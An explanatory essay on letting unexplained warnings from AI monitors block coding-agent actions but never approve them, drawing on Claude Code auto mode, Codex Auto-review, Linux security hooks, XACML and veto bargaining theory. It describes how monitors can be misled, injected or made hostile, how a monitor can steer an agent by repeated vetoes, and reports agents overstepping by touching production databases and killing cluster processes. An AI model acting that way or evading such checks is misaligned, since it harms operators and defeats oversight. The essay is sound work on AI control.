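# Letting unexplained warnings from AI monitors block actions but never approve them

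## Monitors, warnings and the power to block an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or a database client. Companies that deploy agents often add a second system, a monitor, which examines a proposed action, or the agent's internal state, before the action runs and may raise a warning. Many monitors give only unexplained warnings, which are flags or scores without reasons that a person could check, and operators do not fully trust every monitor they use. They can still use such a monitor under a veto-only rule, which lets a warning block an action but never treats the absence of a warning as approval.

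Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to free up space on the database server. The agent runs a few queries, finds a large table called `orders_2019` that no program has read for months, and proposes the command `DROP TABLE orders_2019`, which would delete the table. The deletion is harmless if the table is a leftover copy, but harmful if the shop's accountants open it once a year for an audit. The command is the same in both cases, so a monitor given only the command cannot tell them apart.

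Real agents have come close to this. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists one entry in which an agent tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, the live one that a business depends on.

If the deletion would do harm, the outcome is a hit when the monitor flags it and a miss when it doesn't. If the deletion is harmless, a flag is a false alarm and no flag is a correct pass. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, which depends on the agent and its work. Many monitors compute a score and flag an action when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold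 catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones.

The deletion also needs base permission, which is the approval an action must get from rules or people regardless of the monitor's output. In Claude Code, users and administrators write deny rules, ask rules and allow rules. The software checks them in that order and applies the first match so, as Anthropic explains, a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has similar rules that can allow a command, prompt the user or forbid the command. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest one.

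A veto is a monitor's decision that stops an action with base permission. Under the veto-only rule, an action runs if and only if it has base permission (*B* = 1) and the monitor raises no warning (*W* = 0). Without base permission (*B* = 0), the action does not run, whether or not the monitor raises a warning.

### Opaque monitors and untrusted monitors

A monitor is opaque if it gives no reasons. Suppose it shows only a score of 0.83 beside the proposed deletion. The developer cannot tell whether the monitor reacted to the word `DROP`, to the year in the table's name or to some real fact about the accounts. The developer can check the warning only by investigating the table from scratch. A monitor is untrusted if it may be wrong in unknown ways, if someone may have manipulated it, or if it may work toward goals other than its operators'.

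A monitor doesn't have to explain its decisions to be trustworthy, and an explanation doesn't make it so. A small classifier may output only a number and still deserve confidence on the kinds of action its operators tested, if they trained it themselves, measured it on thousands of past actions and protected it against tampering. The automated reviewer in Codex gives a rationale with its decision. Yet OpenAI's researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. A rationale gives the developer something to check, but it does not establish that the reviewer is sound, or even that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

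Better explanations would help if a monitor is opaque, but if it is untrusted, people need evidence of how it behaves, including under attack. Fluent explanations from a hostile monitor could make the problem worse.

### Four powers

The consequences of a monitor's mistakes depend on whether its operators let it warn, force a human review, veto or approve. Suppose, for example, that the online shop has two databases, a test copy and a production database. The rules let the agent delete tables in the test copy without asking, but a person must approve every deletion in the production database.

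| Power | The monitor flags the deletion | The monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The developer or the agent receives a note; the deletion runs if it has base permission | No change |
| Force a review | A person must approve the deletion, even on the test copy | No change |
| Veto | The deletion does not run on either database, even if a person has approved it | No change |
| Approve | The deletion stops, or the question goes to a person after all | The deletion runs on the production database without a question to anyone |

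Suppose the accountants do need `orders_2019` and the monitor misses the danger. If the monitor can only warn, force a review or veto, the production database keeps the same protection as before, because the developer is still asked to approve the action and may remember the audit. If the monitor can approve actions, the agent deletes the table before anyone hears of the proposal. Such a monitor is a substitute approver, because its silence or assent lets an action run that would otherwise need a person's approval.

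A false alarm takes a glance to check if it produces a warning, and a few minutes if it triggers a review. If it triggers a veto, it holds up the work until someone lifts the veto or finds another way to free the space.

Claude Code offers all four powers through one interface. A hook is a program that Claude Code runs at fixed points in a session, and users can write one that examines each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Hooks guide*, such a hook can add text to the agent's context, which amounts to a warning, or it can return "ask", "deny" or "allow". If several hooks return decisions, the most restrictive one applies. A simpler hook works as a veto-only monitor by returning just an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 2 blocks the action. Code 0 means no objection, and the action then goes through the usual permission checks "because exit 0 doesn't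 approve it". A developer could put a machine-learning model inside this simpler hook and set a threshold on its score, so that its unexplained warnings could block actions but do nothing else.

Whether the veto holds depends partly on the surrounding software. A hook that crashes with some other exit code will usually let the action proceed, unless the user has set the hook to block on failure. A hook's block takes precedence over allow rules, while its "allow" cannot override a deny or ask rule. Anthropic describes an exception for some sessions outside company-managed setups, where installed extensions called mods can approve an action that a hook has blocked. The same documentation suggests that users who dislike prompts can allow all shell commands and add a hook that rejects the few dangerous ones. That hook still has only a veto, but the table deletion already has its base permission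 from the blanket rule, so the hook may be the only remaining check on it.

### Auto mode and Auto-review

The monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their coding agents can approve actions as well as block them. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network connections one at a time. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, does this instead. Anthropic describes it as "a substitute for a human approver". Auto mode began as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that it would be the default for most subscribers, citing among other evidence a study in which the classifier stopped far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. Current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

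In auto mode, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, and the first check that applies decides the outcome. It applies the user's own rules first. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, with exceptions for certain protected files. It sends everything else, mainly shell commands and network operations, to the classifier. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that covers every Python command, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

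Anthropic calls the classifier "a second gate that runs after the permissions system". That description fits deny rules, because the classifier cannot allow an action that a deny rule has blocked. It fits the other rules less well, because it suggests that an action must pass both gates, and most actions in auto mode face only one. If an allow rule matches, the action normally runs without the classifier. If an ask rule matches, the person decides. The classifier judges the actions that no rule has settled, and its approval is the only one they get. A veto-only monitor would instead check actions that already have base permission. Auto mode comes close to this in one case, when it sends a write to a protected file to the classifier even though an allow rule matches.

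The classifier follows rules written in ordinary prose. Hard denials apply whatever the user has asked for. Soft denials can be overridden by listed exceptions, or by a message in which the user directly and specifically describes the action. By default, the classifier blocks the deletion of a resource that holds data if the agent did not create it in the session and the user did not name it. The shop's developer asked for space and named no table, so the classifier should block the deletion of `orders_2019`. If the developer had written "drop orders_2019 on the production server", the classifier could have allowed it. Judging consent is a weak point. The classifier missed 17 percent of a small set of real cases in which agents had overstepped, and in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

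Anthropic also restricts what the classifier receives. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier gets the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from read-only lookups, and a project file of standing instructions. It gets neither the agent's own prose nor the results that tools returned. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not use it to influence the classifier into a bad decision, and the results so that hostile text in a file or web page could not reach the classifier. In the table example, the classifier therefore lacks the agent's query results, which indicate that nothing has read `orders_2019` for months. It also cannot tell whether the agent found the table's name in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss of information to make the classifier harder to manipulate. The company has since supplied some missing context case by case.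 For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted code, Claude Code checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier.

In the design Anthropic published, the review has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to lean toward blocking, produces a single token, yes to block or no to allow. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Auto mode approves the great majority of actions at the first stage, with no written reasoning. Even after a block, the agent in most sessions receives only the name of the rule the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration".

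OpenAI built its equivalent, Auto-review, around a sandbox, a restricted environment in which Codex can read files, edit chosen folders and run local commands. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. Codex requests approval when it needs to act outside the sandbox, and with Auto-review on, a separate reviewer agent handles the request instead of the user. Here too, rules apply before the review. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own configuration, which lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval and either blocks specific dangerous ones or sends them for approval.

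Whether the table deletion reaches the reviewer depends on how the agent accesses the database. Under OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a call to an outside tool always requires approval if the tool's label marks the call as destructive, so a deletion through a properly labelled database connector would reach the reviewer. If the table were in a database file inside the project folder, the command could run within the sandbox without reaching the reviewer.

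The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. The query results could show that `orders_2019` has been idle. But the reviewer also receives whatever the agent wrote in favour of the deletion and any hostile text the tools returned.

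OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate in that switching it on does not add folders that Codex may edit, open the network or weaken protected paths. But it does transfer the power to approve actions from a person to the reviewer. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted a person. Many of the approved actions were probably mundane network calls or short scripts that a person would also have approved. Still, the safety of the arrangement depends mostly on whether the 713 approvals were correct, and a count of sensible denials is no evidence of that.

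Both companies leave some decisions to the user. Codex still asks before it operates a desktop application, and Claude Code still prompts the user when a tool's maker has marked it as needing a person's answer. Both monitors can also keep blocking an action after the user has expressly asked for it. Hard denials in Claude Code's auto mode hold until the user leaves the mode or runs the command personally. In Codex, when a user approves a denied action, the action goes back to the reviewer, which may deny it again.

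### Weaker powers in the same systems

Auto mode includes a separate probe that can only warn. Before the agent reads the results of its tools, the probe scans them for prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers plant in a file or web page in the hope that an agent will obey them. If the agent opened a web page that recommended dropping the orders table to fix an error, the probe could add a warning to the page. The agent would still receive the page and could still propose the deletion, which would then go through the ordinary checks.

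When Claude Code hands part of a task to a subagent, the classifier examines the task description before the subagent starts and can block the handoff. Anthropic placed a check there because, inside the subagent, the parent agent's instruction appears where a user's message would, so an order to delete unused tables would look like the user's request. While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the same checks as the parent's. When it finishes, the classifier reviews what it did but can only warn the parent agent, by putting a security notice at the top of the subagent's report, since withholding the report would not restore a deleted table. Auto mode can also force a human review, but only after repeated blocks, which return the decisions to the user.

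Filters on requests to a model come closer to the veto-only rule. Such a filter can block a prompt before the model answers, but the model may still decline a prompt that the filter allows. The match is only approximate, because a model's willingness to answer is a weaker safeguard than a person's approval or a written rule. Auto mode is itself subject to a filter like this. Anthropic notes that a separate safety check sometimes refuses the classifier's own request, and Claude Code then blocks the action awaiting review. If the check allows the request, the classifier still has to decide on the action.

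Both companies advise against relying completely on their substitute approvers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. The online shop could follow that advice by requiring a person to approve every deletion on the production database, while also letting the same classifier block deletions. The classifier could not then allow the agent to do anything more, but it could still stop legitimate work, wear out the people who handle its warnings, or be used by someone who wants the work stopped. When is it safe to let a system block actions if one would not let it approve them?

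## What a veto-only rule guarantees, and on what conditions

The case for letting an untrusted monitor block actions rests on a small piece of set theory. Let *B* now stand for the whole set of actions that have base permission, and *W* for the set of actions that the monitor flags. Under the veto-only rule, the set *R* of actions that run is

*R* = *B* \ *W*,

which means everything in *B* except what is also in *W*. Taking members out of a set cannot put new ones in, so *R* is a subset of *B* whatever *W* contains. The hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the monitor's goals make no difference. An attacker who took over the online shop's monitor could stop the agent from doing any of its permitted work, but could not get a single unpermitted deletion through. The same holds for several monitors, since *B* \ (*W*₁ ∪ *W*₂) is still a subset of *B*.

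A substitute approver offers no such guarantee. If *A* is the set of actions that would otherwise wait for a person, the actions that run are *B* ∪ (*A* \ *W*). A hostile approver can let everything in *A* run by flagging nothing.

The guarantee weakens as *B* grows, and many users have a very large *B*. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and that many of these rules permitted nearly anything in practice.

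*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which the agent must choose from a fixed list of action types, and a deterministic permission check with no language model inside it allows or denies each proposed action. If every action goes through this check, nothing the model writes can make a denied action run. The paper calls this an authorization guarantee rather than a behavioural one, because the model can still suggest unsafe actions. Similarly, the veto-only rule limits which actions can run but doesn't ensure that those actions are wise.

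### Restrictive hooks in Linux

Linux developers argued about the same rule in 2001. The US National Security Agency had presented a new access-control system for the Linux kernel, the core program that decides, among other things, whether a process may open a file. Several rival systems existed, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wanted a general framework that would let each project load its own security module.

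*Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes how the kernel handles a program's request to open a file. The kernel finds the file, checks for errors and applies the ordinary ownership and permission rules. If the request passes, the kernel reaches a hook, a point where it calls the security module, which can allow the access or return an error. If the ordinary rules refuse the request, the kernel never calls the module. The developers called these hooks restrictive, as opposed to authoritative hooks, which would let the module override the kernel's decision in either direction.

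Their reasons were partly practical. The kernel rejects many requests early, at scattered points in its code, so authoritative hooks would have required many more hooks. Cowan (*Authoritative Hooks*, November 2001) turned down a patch that would have added authoritative hooks. He objected that it was more invasive, and more likely to introduce a bug or let a module accidentally undermine the kernel's own rules.

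Casey Schaufler of the computer maker SGI replied in *Re: Authoritative Hooks* (2001) that these concerns were insignificant beside the "extreme limitations of the restrictive hook scheme", and accused the project of compromising the product to make the sale. SGI was working on access control lists, which can name individual users who may open a file. Such a list sometimes has to grant access that the ordinary rules refuse, which a restrictive module cannot do. *Authoritative hooks*, a slide from the Linux news site LWN, also includes access control lists among the schemes that need more than a veto.

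Schaufler's complaint was about usefulness and did not refute the security argument. Schaufler's view also softened. Schaufler (2006), in *Re: Time to remove LSM*, described the outcome as disappointing but "hardly the end of the world". Posting as cschaufler (2022), in *Authoritative hooks*, Schaufler pointed out an advantage of the restrictive design. If two authoritative modules conflicted, the kernel would need to rank them, and the lower-ranked module would no longer be authoritative. Restrictive modules don't have this problem, because a refusal from any one of them is enough to deny access.

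The Linux design makes an exception for capabilities, which divide the superuser's powers so that a process can be given only the ones it needs. Granting a capability is permissive, and Torvalds had required that a module be able to handle the capabilities logic. The kernel already called `capable()` in more than 500 places, so the developers turned that function into a hook. Through it, a module can grant some accesses that the ordinary ownership check has refused.

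A faulty or malicious module could therefore add permissions through `capable()`, even if all its other hooks were restrictive. Similarly, an operator who wants an agent's monitor to have only a veto has to check every route by which the monitor's output reaches the rest of the system, because the guarantee fails if any one of them can approve an action.

The Linux dispute has come up again among users of Cursor, another coding agent. In *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, ragnoroct asked for hooks that could override a user's stored permissions, because only "deny" had any real effect at the time. A comment in the same discussion reported the more worrying problem that Cursor treated an empty answer from a hook as "allow". A monitor with nothing to report would then be a substitute approver, even if its author had meant to give it only a veto.

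### Deny-overrides in access-control languages

Organisations with many access rules often write them in a dedicated language such as XACML, a widely used standard. An XACML rule can return permit, deny, not applicable or, if evaluation fails, indeterminate. A combining algorithm turns the results of several rules into one.

The algorithm closest to a veto is deny-overrides. Under the definition in *Combining algorithms*, documentation from the authorization software company Axiomatics, any deny makes the result a deny. If there is no deny, any indeterminate answer makes the result indeterminate. If there is neither, any permit makes it a permit. If no rule applies, the result is "not applicable". Another algorithm, permit-unless-deny, permits every request that no rule denies.

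The table compares both algorithms with the veto-only rule when the system combines the permission rules' answer with a monitor's.

| Permission rules | Monitor | Deny-overrides | Permit-unless-deny | Veto-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Not applicable | Permit | Permit | Action runs |
| Permit | Deny | Deny | Deny | Action blocked |
| Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Permit | Action blocked |
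| Not applicable | Permit | Permit | Permit | Action blocked |

Deny-overrides alone does not limit a monitor to vetoing, because in the last row the monitor's permit is enough to authorize an action that no permission rule covers. To get the veto-only rule, the operator must limit the monitor to two answers, "deny" and "not applicable". The component that carries out the decision must also refuse the action when the final answer is "not applicable". Li, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Access Control Policy Combining*, note that XACML defines one type of component that refuses the action in this case and another that permits it. With the permissive type, an action that no rule permits could still run if the monitor answers "not applicable".

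Li and colleagues also found an odd result in XACML 2.0, which treated an error in one policy as a deny when it combined several policies under deny-overrides. In their example, the only deny rule does not apply to the request, a permit rule produces an error, and a separate policy permits the request. The system denies the request, even though it should be permitted whether or not the faulty rule applies. Whoever installs a monitor must similarly decide what happens if it crashes or times out.

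### Safety and liveness

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if its only power is to halt a program. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), treats each run of the program as a sequence of steps. The monitor follows one run at a time and cannot see the future. It can therefore enforce only a policy that judges each run on its own, and only if every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps and no later step can repair it. In symbols, if a run σ violates the policy *P*, then

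there is some *i* such that, for every continuation τ, the run σ[..*i*]τ violates *P*,

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ.

Policies of this kind are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and halt the program if it then tries to send a message.

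A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, for example that the agent finishes a database migration. However long the migration has been stuck, the agent might still finish it, so a monitor can never declare a violation. Halting the agent wouldn't finish the migration anyway. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it. A seller who takes the payment and then does nothing still obeys the policy.

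This analysis supports the veto-only rule for safety properties. Ruling out more runs never violates a safety property, and two halting monitors used together enforce both of their policies. Schneider also points out that a policy can be too strict, since one that forbids every run satisfies any safety property but prevents the program from doing any work.

Vetoing an agent's action differs from halting the agent because the agent carries on afterwards. *More Enforceable Security Policies* distinguishes the power to halt a program from the powers to suppress an action without ending the program and to insert new actions. Monitors with these additional powers can enforce more policies than monitors that can only halt. But skipping a step can also produce a sequence of actions that the original program would never have produced.

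Suppose the shop's agent runs a script that copies `orders_2019` to an archive and then drops the table. If a monitor halts the script at any point, the shop still has the data. If the monitor blocks the copy but lets the script continue, the drop destroys the only copy of the data, even though both commands had base permission and the actions that ran are still a subset of *B*. A monitor could prevent this by enforcing a policy over the whole sequence, such as "never drop a table without archiving it first", which permission rules that judge each command separately cannot enforce.

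### When not acting is harmful

The subset argument covers only which actions are permitted. To conclude that an untrusted veto can do no harm beyond delay and lost work, an operator needs four more premises: leaving an action undone is safe, every action goes through the check, the monitor has no other influence on the agent, and nobody relaxes another check because the monitor exists.

If *H* is the harm that a set of actions causes, the premise that not acting is safe requires *H*(*S*) ≤ *H*(*T*) whenever *S* is a subset of *T*, which means that removing an action must never increase the harm. Many single actions can be removed without increasing it. For example, an unneeded table that stays on the server takes up some of the shop's disk space and does little other harm. The failed archiving is a counterexample, and there are worse ones.

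Suppose the agent is moving the shop's orders to a new table. It closes the shop to customers, copies the orders, points the shop's software to the new table and reopens the shop. If a monitor vetoes the last step, the shop stays closed. If it vetoes the change to the software but allows the reopening, the software writes new orders to the old table. Staff who think the migration succeeded may then look in the new table and not find those orders. Both results are worse than finishing the migration or never starting it.

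A veto is a more serious problem when it blocks a shutdown or a rollback, because it can keep a harmful process running. Say a new version of the shop's payment software charges some customers twice, and the agent proposes to restore the previous version. The faulty software needs no fresh approval for each charge, because it got permission when it went live. If a monitor blocks the rollback, it in effect permits the double charges to continue, which is the kind of power the operator meant to withhold from it. The argument that a hostile monitor "can only block" depends on inaction being harmless, and here inaction leaves the faulty software in place.

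Deadlines make this harder to fix. Schneider considers a rule that nobody should wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since a violation is apparent as soon as the time runs out, but no halting monitor can enforce it because halting a program does not stop time from passing. A monitor could enforce a limit on the number of program steps instead. The shop's payment failure is measured in seconds, and customers keep losing money while somebody investigates an unexplained veto.

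Operators have three main ways to deal with such cases, and each has limits.

One way to keep a veto from leaving an operation half-finished is to group its steps into a transaction, which many databases support and which takes effect as a whole or not at all. If a monitor vetoes any step, the database undoes the earlier ones. An operator can also have the monitor judge a whole plan before the first step. Claude Code's auto mode does something like this on a small scale. According to Anthropic, if the agent joins several shell commands so that each runs only if the previous one succeeded, the classifier judges the whole chain as one action.

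But even if the monitor judges the commands together, the second can still fail after the first has run. A transaction covers only what the database controls, so it cannot undo an email to a customer or a payment that has already reached the bank. And a monitor that approves a long plan in advance must do so before anyone knows what the later steps will encounter.

Another option is to choose a safe default outcome for each action in case it is vetoed. If the action is a deletion, the table stays. If it is reopening the shop, the software returns to the old table and the shop reopens. If it is a payment rollback, the software stops taking payments and calls an engineer. Someone has to choose these defaults beforehand, and the right one may change. Restoring a database backup ten minutes after a faulty release might lose a handful of orders, but restoring it a week later might lose a week's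 worth. In some situations every default does harm, and the engineer then has to choose without an explanation of the warning.

The operator can also exempt protective actions from the veto. If *E* is the set of exempt actions, the actions that run are *B* \ (*W* \ *E*). This is still a subset of *B*, so an exemption cannot let an unpermitted action through. Exempt actions have only the protection they had before the monitor was added. Claude Code has one such exemption. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules cannot remove the EndConversation tool while the agent has any other tool, and hooks do not run on it.

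It is hard to decide which actions are protective. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran. If Anthropic had exempted every command that stops a process, the classifier could not have blocked these. An exemption for a specific procedure, such as "return the payment software to the previous version", is safer than one for a whole type of command.

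### Actions that skip the check

The subset guarantee holds even if an action skips the monitor, as long as the action still has to satisfy the permission rules. In that case, the operator loses only the monitor's help. If an action skips the permission rules, the guarantee fails, and a better monitor doesn't restore it, because the guarantee never depended on the monitor's quality.

Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every action pass the check. Schneider adds that the supervised program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. He also warns that a rule such as "no messages after reading a file" works only if its author has found every way to send a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

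Coding agents make this hard, because a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. Anthropic offers deny and ask rules for shell commands, but says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends a sandbox to enforce limits on file and network access that must hold however the agent phrases a command. To rule out table deletions in the production database, the shop would do better to give the agent an account that cannot delete tables than to block commands containing `DROP`.

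The check also has to examine the same object that the action will affect. Wright and colleagues put their hooks deep inside the kernel partly for this reason. When a request first enters the kernel, it identifies a file only by name, and that name may refer to a different file by the time the kernel opens it. At the shop, a monitor could allow the deletion of a leftover copy of a table just before another process gives the copy's name to the real table. Checking the actual object as late as possible leaves less time for such a change.

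### Relaxing the other checks

Operators can also undo the guarantee. After installing a monitor, they may trust the arrangement more and widen base permission from *B* to a larger set *B*′. The actions that run, *B*′ \ *W*, are then all in *B*′, but some may be outside *B*.

Suppose the shop used to require a person's approval for 1,000 deletions a year, 10 of them harmful. It now allows all of them by rule and relies on a monitor with a hit rate of 0.9, so the monitor has become a substitute approver even though its code has not changed. On average, the monitor stops nine of the harmful deletions and one runs. If the monitor is broken or hostile, all ten can run. The shop may still be better off than before if its reviewers used to catch fewer than nine, but that depends on how good the monitor is, and the subset argument was supposed to hold regardless of the monitor's quality.

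Sometimes a default setting replaces one protection with another. In Claude Code, a user can write a rule that requires confirmation before every shell command. If the user then turns on the sandbox with its default setting, commands inside the sandbox usually run without that confirmation. Anthropic explains that the sandbox boundary "substitutes for that whole-tool prompt". Narrower rules, such as one that requires confirmation before the agent publishes code, still apply. This may well be a worthwhile exchange, because the sandbox limits what a command can reach.

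Even if the rules stay the same, reviewers may also become less careful and approve actions faster once they know that a monitor is checking too. Operators can test whether the rules themselves have been loosened because of the monitor by asking whether they would accept the current permission rules with it switched off. If they wouldn't, they are relying on the monitor for more than a veto.

### Steering by repeated veto

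The remaining premise is that the monitor has no influence except through individual vetoes. This is false for most agents because the agent learns of a veto and tries something else, as developers often intend. In auto mode, the agent is told after a veto to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. Anthropic argues that this makes false alarms tolerable, because a mistaken veto usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

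Designers disagree about how much an agent should learn about why it was blocked. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an agent's proposals against policies written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. After a denial, the agent can use the system's feedback to correct its request, or Lean can repair the request and supply a proof. In *KAIJU* (2026), the agent plans before the checks begin and a blocked step returns only a generic failure, so the agent cannot use the reasons for denials to find out where the limits are.

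A generic failure also prevents an untrusted monitor from sending text to the agent. A hostile monitor that could write its own explanations might block a harmless command and recommend a destructive one. Some interfaces, such as Claude Code's hooks, even let a monitor return an altered version of the agent's command, so it can propose actions as well as block them.

Even a monitor that can only flag or stay silent can influence what the agent does. Suppose the shop's rules permit the agent to free up space in several ways, one of which is to drop `orders_2019`. Each time the agent makes a proposal, it chooses that deletion with probability *q* = 0.1. With no monitor, the shop has a 10 percent chance of losing the table. A hostile monitor that wants the table gone can veto every other proposal and wait. The probability that the agent proposes the deletion within *n* tries is

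1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

For three tries this is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, and for twenty it is about 0.88. The monitor has not added any action to *B*, but it has made a harmful permitted action much more likely than it would be without a monitor. Repeated vetoes therefore give a monitor some power to choose. If the agent could retry forever, the monitor could obtain any permitted action that the agent had a lasting chance of proposing.

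A limit on retries restricts this power. The probability above is at most *nq*, so with *n* tries the monitor can make a given action at most *n* times as likely as it is on a single try. If the agent proposes an action once in a thousand tries, the monitor can raise its probability to about 0.003 with three tries and 0.02 with twenty. Auto mode, for comparison, stops and turns to the user after three consecutive blocks or twenty in total in a session.

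The calculation assumes that each try is independent and that *q* stays the same, which isn't true of an agent that reads its denials. If such an agent has ten equally likely options and never repeats a blocked one, the monitor gets its preferred option with probability 0.3 within three tries and with certainty by the tenth. An agent that instead stops to ask the user after the first veto gives the monitor almost no way to steer its choice.

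Political scientists and economists have studied similar situations, in which one side makes proposals and the other can only accept or reject them. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) analyses a proposer who can try repeatedly but does not know which outcome the veto player likes best. Each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal, and the proposer cannot commit to what it will offer later. When both sides are patient, the veto player's private information can largely remove the proposer's bargaining power, because the veto player can hold out for a better offer and the proposer cannot credibly threaten to stop making offers.

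Ali and colleagues also find equilibria, under some conditions, in which the proposer does as well as if it could commit. The proposer begins with an offer that only veto players with little to gain will accept. If the veto player rejects it, the proposer can infer that the veto player probably has more to gain, and can hold out for better terms later.

A coding agent is usually a weaker bargainer than the proposer in this model, because it doesn't try to infer the monitor's goal and it treats a veto as a reason to change course. But the shop can supply the commitment that the proposer lacks by fixing in software, before the agent starts work, how many vetoes the agent may receive before a person takes over. It can also shorten the list of actions available for the monitor to choose from. If dropping a production table always needs a person's approval, no number of vetoes can steer the agent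 into deleting `orders_2019` without that approval.

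## What an unexplained warning shows, and what its absence shows

Restricting a monitor to vetoes limits the damage it can do but doesn't give anyone a reason to act on its warnings. If the monitor flags the deletion of `orders_2019` and shows only a score, the developer needs to know how much the flag raises the probability that the deletion will do harm.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer from the base rate *p*, the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Of all proposed actions, a share *hp* are harmful and flagged, and a share *f*(1 − *p*) are harmless and flagged. The probability that a flagged action is harmful is therefore

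P(harm | warning) = *hp* / [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

The monitor misses a share (1 − *h*)*p* and correctly passes a share (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*), so

P(harm | silence) = (1 − *h*)*p* / [(1 − *h*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)].

Suppose that 1 percent of the agent's proposals are harmful, and that the monitor flags 80 percent of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Over 10,000 proposals, the average result is:

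| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 | 13.9% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 | 0.2% |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

A warning raises the probability of harm from 1 percent to about 14 percent, so about six warnings in seven are still false alarms. Without a warning, the probability falls to about 0.2 percent, or one action in 470.

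The same calculation is easier to reuse in odds form. Before the monitor runs, the odds of harm are 1 to 99. A warning multiplies them by *h*/*f*, which is 16 here, and silence multiplies them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*), which is about 0.21. Both multipliers depend on the monitor, but the starting odds depend on the agent and its work. If 10 percent of production deletions are harmful, a warning about one means a 64 percent chance of harm, and silence still leaves a 2.3 percent chance. An unflagged production deletion would then be more likely to be harmful than an average action that no monitor has examined, for which the chance is 1 percent.

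It also follows that the absence of a warning from an informative monitor is evidence that the action is safe. The probabilities of harm after a warning and after no warning, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, must average to the original 1 percent, so if a warning raises the probability, the absence of one must lower it. The absence of a warning is uninformative only when *h* = *f*, meaning the monitor flags harmful and harmless actions equally often, and in that case its warnings are uninformative too.

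### Why silence is still not permission

Under the veto-only rule, a monitor's silence doesn't count toward permission for an action. This looks wasteful, because the shop must still have a person approve an unflagged deletion even though the risk is almost five times lower when the monitor is silent.

The 0.2 percent is an average over all the times the monitor stays silent, and someone who controls the monitor can choose which harmful actions it doesn't flag. A monitor under hostile control could flag 80 percent of harmful actions during testing and for months afterwards, yet stay silent on the one deletion its controller wants. Its hit rate for that deletion is zero, so if it still flags 5 percent of harmless actions, its silence raises the probability of harm slightly, from 1 percent to 1.05 percent. The shop can't detect this from the monitor's record, because the record comes from other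 actions.

An attacker who can mislead the monitor can often mislead the agent too, for example with the same hostile text, so the base rate of harmful proposals may rise just when the monitor fails. If half of the agent's proposals in such a session are harmful and the monitor flags none of them, an unflagged action has a 50 percent chance of doing harm.

Even when a monitor is honest, operators know less about its hit rate than about its false-alarm rate. They can measure false alarms on everyday work, since nearly all of it is harmless. Measuring the hit rate takes harmful actions, which are so rare that testers usually have to stage them. The next real one may look different from the staged ones. Suppose the true hit rate is 40 percent, not the 80 percent operators assumed. The chance of harm after a warning is then 7.5 percent, about half what they thought, and the chance after silence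 is 0.63 percent, three times what they thought. When false alarms are uncommon, how much silence lowers the chance of harm depends almost entirely on the hit rate.

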